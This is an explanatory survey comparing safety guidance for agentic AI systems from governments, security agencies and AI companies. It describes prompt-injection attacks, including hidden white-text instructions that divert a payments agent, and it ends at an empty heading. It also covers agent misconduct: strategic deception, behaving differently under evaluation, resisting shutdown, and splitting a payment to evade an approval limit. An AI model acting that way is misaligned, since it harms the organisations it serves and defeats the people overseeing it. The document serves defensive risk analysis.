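# Safety guidelines for agentic AI systems: what existing frameworks cover and where they diverge

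## AI agents and the documents that give guidance on their safety

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools. A chatbot can suggest a date for a meeting, while an agent with access to a calendar and an email account can check who is free, choose the date, send the invitations and rearrange the meeting if somebody declines. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and automate office work. Since 2023, and mostly since late 2025, governments, security bodies and AI companies have published guidance, nearly all of it voluntary, on how to build and run agents safely.

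### What an agent consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight parts of an agent. It comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency in charge of the country's digital industries. Three of the parts, the model, instructions and memory, also appear in an ordinary chatbot application. The model, usually a large language model, interprets requests and produces responses. Instructions, written in plain language, set the agent's role and limits. The developer usually supplies them in a "system prompt", which the model receives along with whatever the user types. Memory holds information from earlier in the task or from past sessions.

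Planning, tools and protocols turn that application into an agent. Planning means the model can write out the steps for a task. Tools let it carry out those steps, for instance by writing to a file, querying a database or making a payment. Protocols are shared formats for communication. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another.

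The remaining parts are controls and logs. IMDA distinguishes between access controls, which limit what an agent can see or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour; and requirements that a human approve certain actions. Logs record actions and decisions so that people can later trace what happened. IMDA added controls and logs to its list of core parts in version 1.5, in May 2026.

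An agent works in a loop in which the model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. The software that runs this loop is called the "harness". The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, uses the word for the whole layer around the model that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) similarly describes four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. Anthropic notes that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with excessive permissions, so safety testing the model alone leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexamined.

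Developers also combine agents into multi-agent systems, in which agents pass work or information to one another. IMDA describes three simple arrangements. Agents can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input. A supervising agent can call on specialist agents as it would call on tools. A "swarm" of agents can work at the same time and hand tasks over as needed. One advantage of dividing the work is that each agent can have its own narrow set of permissions, whereas a single agent would need all of them.

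### A term without an agreed definition

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. Its working description covers systems that plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal the user sets. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, cites definitions from half a dozen fields, including cybernetics, reinforcement learning and philosophy, but does not choose between them.

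OpenAI's researchers had taken another route in 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, saw no clear line between agents and a model such as GPT-4, so they defined a matter of degree, which they called "agenticness". A system has more of it the better it can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adaptably and with limited supervision. They split the idea into four components:

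- Goal complexity concerns how hard and how varied the goals are. A system that answers analytical questions about both law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two subjects.
- Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which the system succeeds. A program that plays every board game expertly exceeds a chess program here.
- Adaptability is the capacity to cope with the unexpected, which rule-based customer-service software largely lacks.
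- Independent execution is the extent to which the system can do without human intervention, as some cars can under certain circumstances.

Official bodies have mostly treated agents as a category of system rather than as a matter of degree. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cybersecurity authorities from the other "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), covers systems that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, similarly defines an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model and software that equips it with tools. It uses the term "SI agents" throughout. SI stands for "Super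 Intelligence", now the US government's preferred term for AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

The definitions differ slightly. ASD and its partners stress that agents accomplish "underspecified objectives", while the US agencies refer to "a specified goal". Both descriptions can fit the same agent, since a user may name the goal and leave the means open. But an agent that follows a detailed written procedure from start to finish fits the ASD description poorly, while IMDA counts it as an agent with little autonomy. Agencies could therefore give a company different answers about whether their guidance covers its half-automated workflow.

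### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA uses two concepts, which it credits to the World Economic Forum, to describe how agents differ by degree. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and how closely humans are involved.

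IMDA illustrates action-space and autonomy with a software-engineering agent at four settings. In the most restricted setting, the agent can list the files in a directory but must ask before reading any of them, and it cannot write files or access the web. Its action-space and autonomy are both small. In another setting, the agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it still cannot write files or connect to outside systems. Its action-space remains small, but it has considerable autonomy because it chooses where to look.

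The company could instead let the agent browse the web and modify files, but require it to follow a fixed procedure or get human approval for each step. The agent would then have a large action space but little autonomy. If the company dropped those requirements and also let the agent run tests and deploy new features, it would have a large action space and a lot of autonomy. It could find a fault, write a fix and deploy it before anyone reviewed the change.

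Distinguishing the scope of an agent's actions from its autonomy is useful because a company can adjust each separately. It can let a read-only agent work unsupervised at modest risk, or require approvals for an agent that must make changes and accept the delay. IMDA's risk assessment method reflects this distinction by treating scope as a factor in how severe a failure would be and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is.

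Autonomy itself has two sources. Instructions can prescribe every step or leave the plan to the agent's judgement. Human involvement, in IMDA's scheme, has four levels:

- The agent proposes, and a human reviews and approves every action.
- The two collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the human can take over at any time.
- The agent operates and asks only at critical steps or failures, for example before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
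- The agent operates without approvals, and humans may audit its actions afterwards.

Some agents don't fit the scheme well. A computer-use agent's main tool is a computer and a browser, which it can use to click, scroll and type as a person would. A list of its tools would have one entry and show very little of what it can do, so the important thing to know is which accounts it can log into.

### Why a system that acts needs different guidance

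A chatbot's text has no effect until someone acts on it, so the reader may catch a mistake first. An agent can act before anyone has that chance. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". If a chatbot picks the wrong Mike, the user gets a draft addressed to the wrong person. An agent may already have sent confidential information to a stranger. Misreading an ambiguous request is enough to cause this harm, without an attacker or a malfunction in the usual sense.

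Shavit and colleagues pointed out that agents often need long sequences of correct actions, so rare errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). This figure is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, and some steps matter more than others. Still, it shows why a model that seems reliable in conversation can be less reliable as an agent.

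Guidance for chatbots can focus on what a model should and should not write, but guidance for agents has to cover permissions, approvals, logs and ways of stopping the system, much as a company's rules for staff do.

Safety guidance for agents also has to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. ASD and its partners describe an agent that monitors incoming email. An attacker sends a phishing message containing text meant for the agent, which reads the message, treats the text as an instruction and downloads malware. This can happen without the attacker having the user's password or the user opening anything.

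The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the email all reach the model in one combined prompt, and Díaz and colleagues write that current models do not rigorously separate these parts. Each pass through the planning loop brings in new outside text, which gives an attacker another opportunity. If an agent summarises a document and stores a planted instruction from it in memory as a "fact", that instruction can influence unrelated tasks later.

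Chatbots are vulnerable to prompt injection too, and ASD and its partners class it among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. With an agent, the attacker also gains the use of the agent's tools, with the user's authority. The US agencies' guidance concerns incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as *instructed* by the attacker. An agent that leaks a file in pursuit of its own task therefore counts as the primary cause of what they call a "control incident", while one that leaks it because of a hidden command does not, even though the damage may be identical.

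### OpenAI's paper of 2023

This guidance begins with a paper by Shavit and colleagues, which OpenAI published in December 2023. Models such as GPT-4, they wrote, could then complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and the paper is largely about systems that did not yet exist. In their main example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

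Several parties could have helped prevent this. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept purchasing authority, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on baseline practices for each party, so that after an accident people could see who had not followed them. They named three principal parties: the model developer, the system deployer and the user. Their "system deployer" both builds the agent around the model and operates it. Much of the later guidance needs to separate those roles, because a bank may buy its agent from a vendor. The vendor is then the agent developer and the bank is the deployer.

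They proposed seven practices:

1. Evaluate whether the agent suits the task.
2. Limit its action-space and require approval for important actions.
3. Give it cautious default behaviour.
4. Make its activity legible to the user.
5. Monitor it automatically, with a second AI system if need be.
6. Make its actions attributable to somebody.
7. Keep the ability to interrupt it.

The paper follows its seven practices with open questions, including how to keep human approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". The researchers wrote that the practices alone would not suffice even for the systems of the time. They deliberately left out the security of agents against attackers who try to hijack them. They expected this to be a significant challenge that would require its own practices.

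### From company papers to official guidance

Company security teams took up that omitted subject in 2025. In April, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests systems by trying to make them fail, released a catalogue of the ways agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced the catalogue to security professionals and machine-learning engineers. In May, Google's paper set out three principles: agents need well-defined human controllers, limited powers, and observable actions and planning. In August, Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, whose principles cover human control, transparency, users' expectations, privacy and security. Guidance from outside the AI companies came at the end of the year. The World Economic Forum published *AI Agents in Action* in November, and OWASP, a volunteer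 community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, issued a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December.

Several governments published guidance on AI agents in 2026. Singapore launched its framework at Davos on 22 January. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as the first in the world to give enterprises a comprehensive guide. That claim is easier to defend if it is limited to governments, because the World Economic Forum had published a document two months earlier. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks*, found the Forum's treatment of risk and governance less detailed than Singapore's. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management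 profile for agents in February. The Five Eyes agencies released joint guidance on 1 May, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), and Chinese authorities also issued documents during the year. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a companion report on agents to the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities. The companion report has ten principles, several of which closely resemble OpenAI's seven. The US agencies published their key practices in October. Johnson reports that, over the preceding summer, several AI companies disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

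### The main documents

The table lists the documents by date of first publication. "Official advice" means a public body issued the document and nobody is legally required to follow it.

| Document | Issuer | Date and latest version | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* | Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI | December 2023 | Model developers, deployers and users | Developer's proposal, now mainly of historical interest |
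| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024, applying in stages | Providers and deployers of AI systems in the EU | Law |
| *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* | Microsoft | April 2025; version 2.0, June 2026 | Security professionals and engineers | Security catalogue |
| *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* | Díaz and colleagues at Google | May 2025 | Developers of agent products | Developer's own policy |
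| Framework for trustworthy agents | Anthropic | August 2025; follow-up, April 2026 | Agent developers and policymakers | Developer's own policy |
| *AI Agents in Action* | World Economic Forum | November 2025 | Organisations that adopt agents | Voluntary guidance from a non-governmental body |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | December 2025 | Agent developers and security teams | Security catalogue |
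| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* | IMDA, Singapore | January 2026; version 1.5, 20 May, updated 5 June | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Official advice |
| Agentic AI risk-management profile | CLTC, Berkeley | February 2026 | Developers and deployers | Voluntary academic guidance |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | ASD and five partner agencies | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Official advice |
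| Documents on agents | Chinese authorities | 2026 | Organisations in China | Official documents |
| Companion report on agentic risk management | Bengio and colleagues | July 2026 | Developers, deployers and policymakers | Expert report |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | NIST, NSA and CISA, United States | October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Official advice |

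Unlike the other documents, the EU AI Act was written for AI systems in general and covers agents only as one kind of AI system. The security catalogues are also a different kind of text. Microsoft's red team calls its list in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", meaning that engineers should check whether each kind of failure could happen in their own system.

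A document's intended audience matters as much as its status. The US agencies write primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and mention only that the practices may also apply to deployers. A shop that rents a customer-service agent would find Singapore's framework more useful, since IMDA wrote it for organisations in that position.

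These documents go out of date quickly. IMDA revised its framework within four months, with feedback from more than 60 companies. Microsoft released the second version of its guidance after a year of tests on working agents, and added seven categories of failure. Its reasons for the revision include OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform launched in January 2026, and the spread of MCP. An early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025.

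The Five Eyes guidance has also grown in stages. Canada's edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), appeared in July and was updated in September. ASD published further advice on adoption on 24 July (ASD, 2026), advice on agents that take unexpected actions on 11 August (ASD, 2026), and later separate guidance on harnesses.

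## Which risks the frameworks list and which they leave out

The main documents describe many of the same failures under different names, largely because they classify failures by different principles. *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, an essay on operational risk, separates causes (such as prompt injection), events (such as an unauthorised payment) and impacts (such as the loss of money), which many risk registers mix up. A company that lists causes will look for ways to block attacks, while one that lists events will look for ways to catch bad actions, whatever triggered them.

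### How each list sorts its risks

IMDA sorts risks by outcome and lists five. An erroneous action is a mistake, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date. An unauthorised action is one the agent isn't permitted to take, such as proceeding without an approval that company policy requires. Biased actions lead to unfair results, for example in hiring or choosing suppliers. Data breaches include wrongly altering sensitive data as well as leaking it. Disruption of connected systems includes deleting a company's production code or overwhelming an outside service with requests.

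IMDA discusses the causes of risks separately. It considers these causes familiar from ordinary software and language models, though they appear in new places. For example, an agent that hallucinates may make a plan that cannot work or call a tool that does not exist.

ASD and its partners sort risks by where they come from:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, or when somebody steals or imitates its identity.
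- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up. For example, a system may check the agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that misread a request, take harmful shortcuts, deceive people or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components, which let a fault in one place spread to others.
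- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why an agent acted as it did, because the chain of decisions is long and the logs are huge or fragmented.

These headings overlap. ASD and its partners discuss prompt injection mainly as a behaviour risk, but an attacker gains little from it unless the agent also has useful privileges.

OWASP (2025) presents its Top 10 as the most critical security risks facing agents, and more than 100 specialists helped to compile it. The entries are patterns of attack or failure, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises along these lines:

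1. Agent goal hijack: injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses legitimate tools harmfully, because of ambiguous instructions, unsafe combinations or manipulated results.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: somebody exploits access that the agent holds on another's behalf.
4. Supply-chain vulnerabilities: a third-party tool, plugin or agent contains tampered material.
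5. Unexpected code execution: code that the agent writes or calls runs in ways nobody intended.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false information in the agent's stores biases its later actions.
7. Insecure communication between agents: an attacker fakes, intercepts or alters their messages.
8. Cascading failures: one fault spreads through agents and tools until it affects the whole system.
9. Exploitation of human trust: people approve unsafe actions because they trust the agent.
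10. Rogue agents: an agent drifts, or an attacker compromises it, and it causes harm beyond its intended scope.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They insisted that its risks were not theoretical and named a real case for six of the ten. The four without one included insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, so their evidence was thinner for risks among several agents than for attacks on a single agent.

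For Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the company's red team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. The team classified each failure as a security or safety failure, and as novel or existing. Security failures damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society, and include giving some users worse service than others. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing failures, such as bias and hallucination, can become more likely or more damaging in agents.

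All seven categories that Microsoft added in 2026 concern security. In goal hijacking, an attacker plants instructions that look like part of the task but replace its aim. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces information early in a long session that skews the agent's later reasoning, though no single step looks suspicious. The other five cover tampered components, abuse of MCP and plugins, compromised agents that claim false permissions, hidden commands in images or screen elements, and agents that reveal their inner workings to an attacker.

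Other documents use different organizing schemes. The Berkeley profile follows NIST's general AI risk management framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has been drafting a specification that divides the agent into layers for perception, planning, memory and action. A separate TC260 research report has a category for multi-agent systems, which includes overloaded resources, conflicts that end in deadlock, and hallucinations that spread from agent to agent. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* in effect sorts hazards by remedy, by pairing each of ten hazards with one of its ten principles.

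### One wrong payment under each list

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, can edit supplier records and may pay up to €10,000 without approval. An attacker breaks into a supplier's email account and sends an €8,400 invoice. In white text on a white background, the attacker tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays the attacker.

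The table shows how the lists would classify this failure and which remedy each classification suggests. The documents recommend many other measures too.

| List | Name for the failure | Remedy the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Erroneous action, and possibly an unauthorised one | Approval before payment, and a map of how untrusted data can reach the payment tool |
| ASD and partners | Malicious exploitation, made worse by broad privileges | Filters for injected instructions, and separate agents for reading mail and paying |
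| OWASP | Agent goal hijack | Detection of injected instructions |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection from outside content, leading to goal hijacking | Strict separation of trusted instructions from retrieved text |
| Berkeley profile | A security risk for the company to map | Whatever tests and controls the company then chooses |
| TC260's draft layers | A failure of perception that takes effect through action | Checks at each layer |
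| *Singapore Consensus* companion report | An attack that ordinary robustness tests may miss | Red-teaming of the agent and its tools |

The company's rules determine whether the payment was unauthorised in IMDA's sense. The agent had permission to spend €8,400. If company policy requires someone to call a supplier before changing its bank details, the agent exceeded its authority by skipping that step. Otherwise, it made an error within its authority, and the company's procedures lacked a necessary check.

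ASD and its partners describe a very similar case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, because a trusted party misuses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent did make the payments. The agencies classify this as a privilege risk, which suggests limiting the agent's access, whereas a company that classified it as prompt injection might only buy a better filter.

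Small changes to the story would change which labels apply. If the agent stored the false account number in its memory and used it again the next month, OWASP's category of memory poisoning would also fit. If a clerk approved the payment because the agent explained it convincingly, the failure would include exploitation of human trust. Microsoft's remedy for that version is to build the approval request from the underlying tool call, not from the agent's description. The agent might ask the clerk to "pay the March packaging invoice". A request built from the tool call could show the account number, and the clerk might notice that it was new.

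In a version of this case without an attacker, the finance director tells the agent to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. One invoice is for €27,000 and the person who approves large payments is on leave, so the agent makes three payments of €9,000. The money reaches the right supplier, but the agent has evaded the approval limit.

IMDA's category of unauthorised actions easily covers this case. ASD and its partners call it "specification gaming", in which a system technically achieves its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. OWASP's rogue-agent category could fit, and so could tool misuse if the instruction was ambiguous. Microsoft's new category of goal hijacking does not fit, because it requires somebody to plant an instruction. Under the October 2026 guidance from the US agencies, the agent itself would be the cause, since nobody told it to split the payment, although the agencies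 are mainly concerned with far more serious actions.

### Unfair treatment and harm to outsiders

Coverage of bias is one of the clearest differences among the lists. IMDA gives it a category of its own, and Microsoft's original taxonomy includes it among the safety failures. OWASP's list, which covers security, has no entry for it. In their account of risks, ASD and its partners mention bias mainly as something that interactions between agents can amplify, and they advise operators to monitor for it.

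A payments agent could be unfair without causing a security incident. It might pay large suppliers first because it has learned that they complain sooner, so that small firms regularly wait an extra month. Every payment would be accurate and within the agent's permissions, and the logs would be complete. The company would discover the pattern only by comparing how long different suppliers wait. A team working through OWASP's ten entries would have no particular reason to make that comparison.

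The lists also give less attention to people outside the organisation that runs the agent. IMDA assesses the potential severity of a failure by factors such as sensitive data, the importance of the business processes involved and whether the action is reversible. Several of its examples do affect outsiders, such as patients with wrong medical appointments and outside services that receive too many requests. Microsoft goes further in principle, since its definition of a safety failure extends to society at large.

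An agent can harm outsiders even when the user's request is harmless. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man's agent hacked a system after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that agents can satisfy all ten of its principles and still contribute to harms that spread through society to people not involved in operating them, but it leaves those harms to future research.

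### Risks among several agents

All the main lists now include multi-agent failures, but not all the same kind. The security documents mostly cover trust. OWASP lists fake messages between agents, and Microsoft warns that a compromised agent may misrepresent its role to a supervising agent that does not check. The usual remedy is for each agent to prove its identity cryptographically, so that no agent gains authority merely from its place in the workflow.

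This helps only if an agent is an impostor or an attacker has altered its messages. IMDA added a set of problems to its framework in May 2026 that can occur among genuine agents:

- Miscoordination happens when agents understand the same task differently and work towards different goals.
- Conflict happens when their goals clash. A customer-service agent may offer refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks them.
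- Collusion can develop without an instruction to collude. Pricing agents at rival companies could watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones.
- Agent sprawl means that an organisation has created so many agents that nobody manages them centrally.

Collusion also harms outsiders, because customers pay the higher prices. The companies may even regard their agents as successful. IMDA notes that researchers have studied this behaviour in ordinary pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents built on language models. It also says that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk.

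Cascades fall between the security documents' concerns and IMDA's additions because they can start with an attack or an innocent mistake. In IMDA's example, an agent hallucinates an inventory figure, and orders placed in later steps are far too large or too small. ASD and its partners describe a more complicated case, in which agents repeatedly replan a badly divided task until they strain the system's resources. Some agents then hallucinate results that others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread through the system. The agencies note that no single bug causes the collapse.

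IMDA cites work by the Australian Gradient Institute, whose list of multi-agent failures includes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. To guard against a single unreliable agent, ASD and its partners recommend having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but these failures could leave a company with much less protection than it expects. Suppose one checking agent misses 5 per cent of bad payments. If a second agent makes independent errors at the same rate, both will miss a bad payment only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If both agents run on the same model and have identical blind spots, the figure stays at 5 per cent.

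### Misaligned and self-improving agents

The documents differ most over agents that pursue aims nobody gave them. ASD and its partners discuss the subject at some length for a cybersecurity guide. They write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", meaning they give false information or hide their abilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They recommend varying the timing and conditions of tests and probing for abilities an agent has not shown.

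OWASP groups several risks under one category, "rogue agents". Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate the term with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Microsoft's summary includes both agents that drift and agents that an attacker compromises. ASD and its partners use the term mainly for compromised agents and put deception elsewhere, so two security teams that agree to test for rogue agents could run quite different tests.

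The Berkeley profile goes further than most deployment guidance by including agents that acquire resources without permission, copy themselves or resist shutdown. IMDA's chapter on risks has no category for deception. It uses "semantic misalignment" to describe an agent that misinterprets what its user wants, not one that pursues an aim of its own. Microsoft's 2026 additions do not include deception by an agent that nobody has attacked.

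The companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* is unusually explicit about this limit. Its practical advice, meant for organisations that already run agents, covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It excludes "the effective pursuit of misaligned goals by agents functioning exactly as engineered", which it describes as a broader systemic risk. The report does warn that a capable agent may resist shutdown, and the main *Singapore Consensus* makes research on AI that undermines human control a priority.

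Self-improving agents fall into a similar gap. Some agents change through experience, by adding to their memory or revising their own methods, so the agent in use may differ from the one that passed its tests. The companion report cites work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in which storing particular experiences in memory made such agents less safe. The report calls for methods that treat the agent as a "moving target" but leaves them for future work. ASD and its partners would forbid agents to change their own privileges, and Microsoft says that agents built in its Copilot Studio cannot alter their own logic unless somebody republishes them. These rules offer partial protection, but they don't stop an agent from learning unsafe behavior within its existing powers.

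### What frontier safety frameworks add

Developers of the most capable models also have separate documents, called frontier safety frameworks, that describe what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It required safeguards before release for models that reached the "High" threshold, and also during development for those that reached "Critical". Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

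These frameworks therefore cover some of what the deployment guidance leaves out, but they address a different decision. OpenAI must decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while the manufacturer must decide whether its agent may edit bank details. A fairly weak model can fall below every dangerous-capability threshold and still pay the wrong supplier, and a highly capable model may pose little risk to a company that uses it only to summarise public documents.

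The frameworks overlap somewhat. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, also recommends identifying agents so that people can monitor them, and undoing their actions when something goes wrong. But the companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* finds that most risk frameworks for general-purpose AI give limited attention to problems specific to agents. A deployer also has few ways to check a developer's judgement about a model's hidden aims. Mostly, it can only read what the developer publishes and limit what the agent can do.

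### Should deployment guidance cover more than security?

There are good reasons to keep the scope narrow. ASD and its partners argue that AI agents are IT systems and that organisations should manage them within their existing cybersecurity programmes, which already have staff and tested methods. A security team can plant a hidden instruction in an email and see whether the agent obeys it. Testing whether an agent has a hidden aim is much harder, and a company that rents its model could not retrain it to remove one.

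Many security controls also work regardless of what caused the problem. If the manufacturer's payment system blocks transfers to a new account until someone has phoned the supplier, that rule stops a wrong payment whether it came from an attacker, a hallucinated account number or a deceptive agent. Microsoft's findings support monitoring whole sessions as a defence against attackers who proceed in small steps, and the same monitoring could reveal that an agent had split one invoice into three payments.

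Talk of misalignment can distract from human mistakes, too. Scientific American quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, on agents that hacked systems during tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She objects to describing this as "going rogue". She says people gave the agents a task in flawed or permissive environments, and the agents found shortcuts, as machine-learning systems have long done.

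But Mitchell's point also supports a wider scope. If unintended shortcuts are an old and ordinary feature of machine learning, guidance should prepare companies for them, whatever it calls them. Scientific American notes that an agent with a broad goal and real-world access can cause damage without any agenda. Microsoft warns that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve. A list of attacks would not lead a company to look for such behavior, and least privilege would not prevent harm the agent can do within its permissions.

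Leaving out deception is also a problem because much deployment guidance relies on tests before release and on records of what the agent did. These safeguards are weaker if the agent behaves better when it detects a test or gives a false account of its work. A deployer can allow for this without explaining the agent's motives. It can compare the agent's account with the bank's own records, and it can follow the advice of ASD and its partners to run agents where they cannot write to the logs.

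## Where agents may be used and what they may access

Official bodies disagree most sharply about which tasks an organisation should give to an agent. ASD and its Five Eyes partners tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Singapore's IMDA sets no such limit and instead asks each deployer to assess how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether the risk remaining after controls is tolerable.

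One of IMDA's case studies shows the difference. Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, uses agents to read clients' tax submissions, property documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and human reviewers approve the result. The data is among the most sensitive a bank holds, so the task falls outside the Five Eyes limit however well the bank supervises the agents.

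### Each side's reasons

The Five Eyes agencies write that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible", because evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. Standards and security tools are also immature, and controls designed for human staff do not always work on agents. Until this improves, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation may be able to simplify or drop the process instead.

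IMDA agrees that ordinary rule-based software suits some tasks better and that some risk always remains. But it wants organisations to be able to adopt agents with confidence, and holds that the risk depends on the details of each use, such as how much error the work can tolerate.

The Five Eyes guidance's limit to low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with its other recommendations. ASD and its partners also recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, but an organisation that kept strictly to low-risk tasks would have few such actions to approve. In July, ASD (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It still referred readers to the May guidance, so a cautious organisation could reasonably treat low-risk work as either a starting point or a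 limit.

Even the strict reading requires a risk assessment, because somebody has to decide which tasks are low-risk. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is close to what Singapore recommends.

### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA lists factors that affect the impact of a failure, its likelihood or both. The examples in the table are mostly IMDA's own.

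| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customer data, especially if the agent's memory persists between sessions |
| External systems | Both | Internal tools and trusted documents | Third-party services and the open web |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading, with a few set tools | Writing, or full use of a computer |
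| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing outsiders or entering a contract |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An in-house agent with full visibility | A vendor's agent with little transparency |
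| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand over tasks |

Access to external systems creates two kinds of risk. An agent can leak data or overload someone else's service when it sends data out, and it may pick up injected instructions when it takes data in.

IMDA assigns no weights or cut-off scores to the factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. Adding up scores could also mislead them, because some factors are much worse in combination. An agent that holds customer data but has no outside connections is hard to exploit, and one that reads the web but holds no secrets has little to leak. If a single agent holds customer data, reads the web and can send messages, an attacker can plant an instruction on a web page telling it to send them the data. "Taint tracing", which IMDA recommends, would reveal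 this route by mapping how untrusted data can move through a system.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

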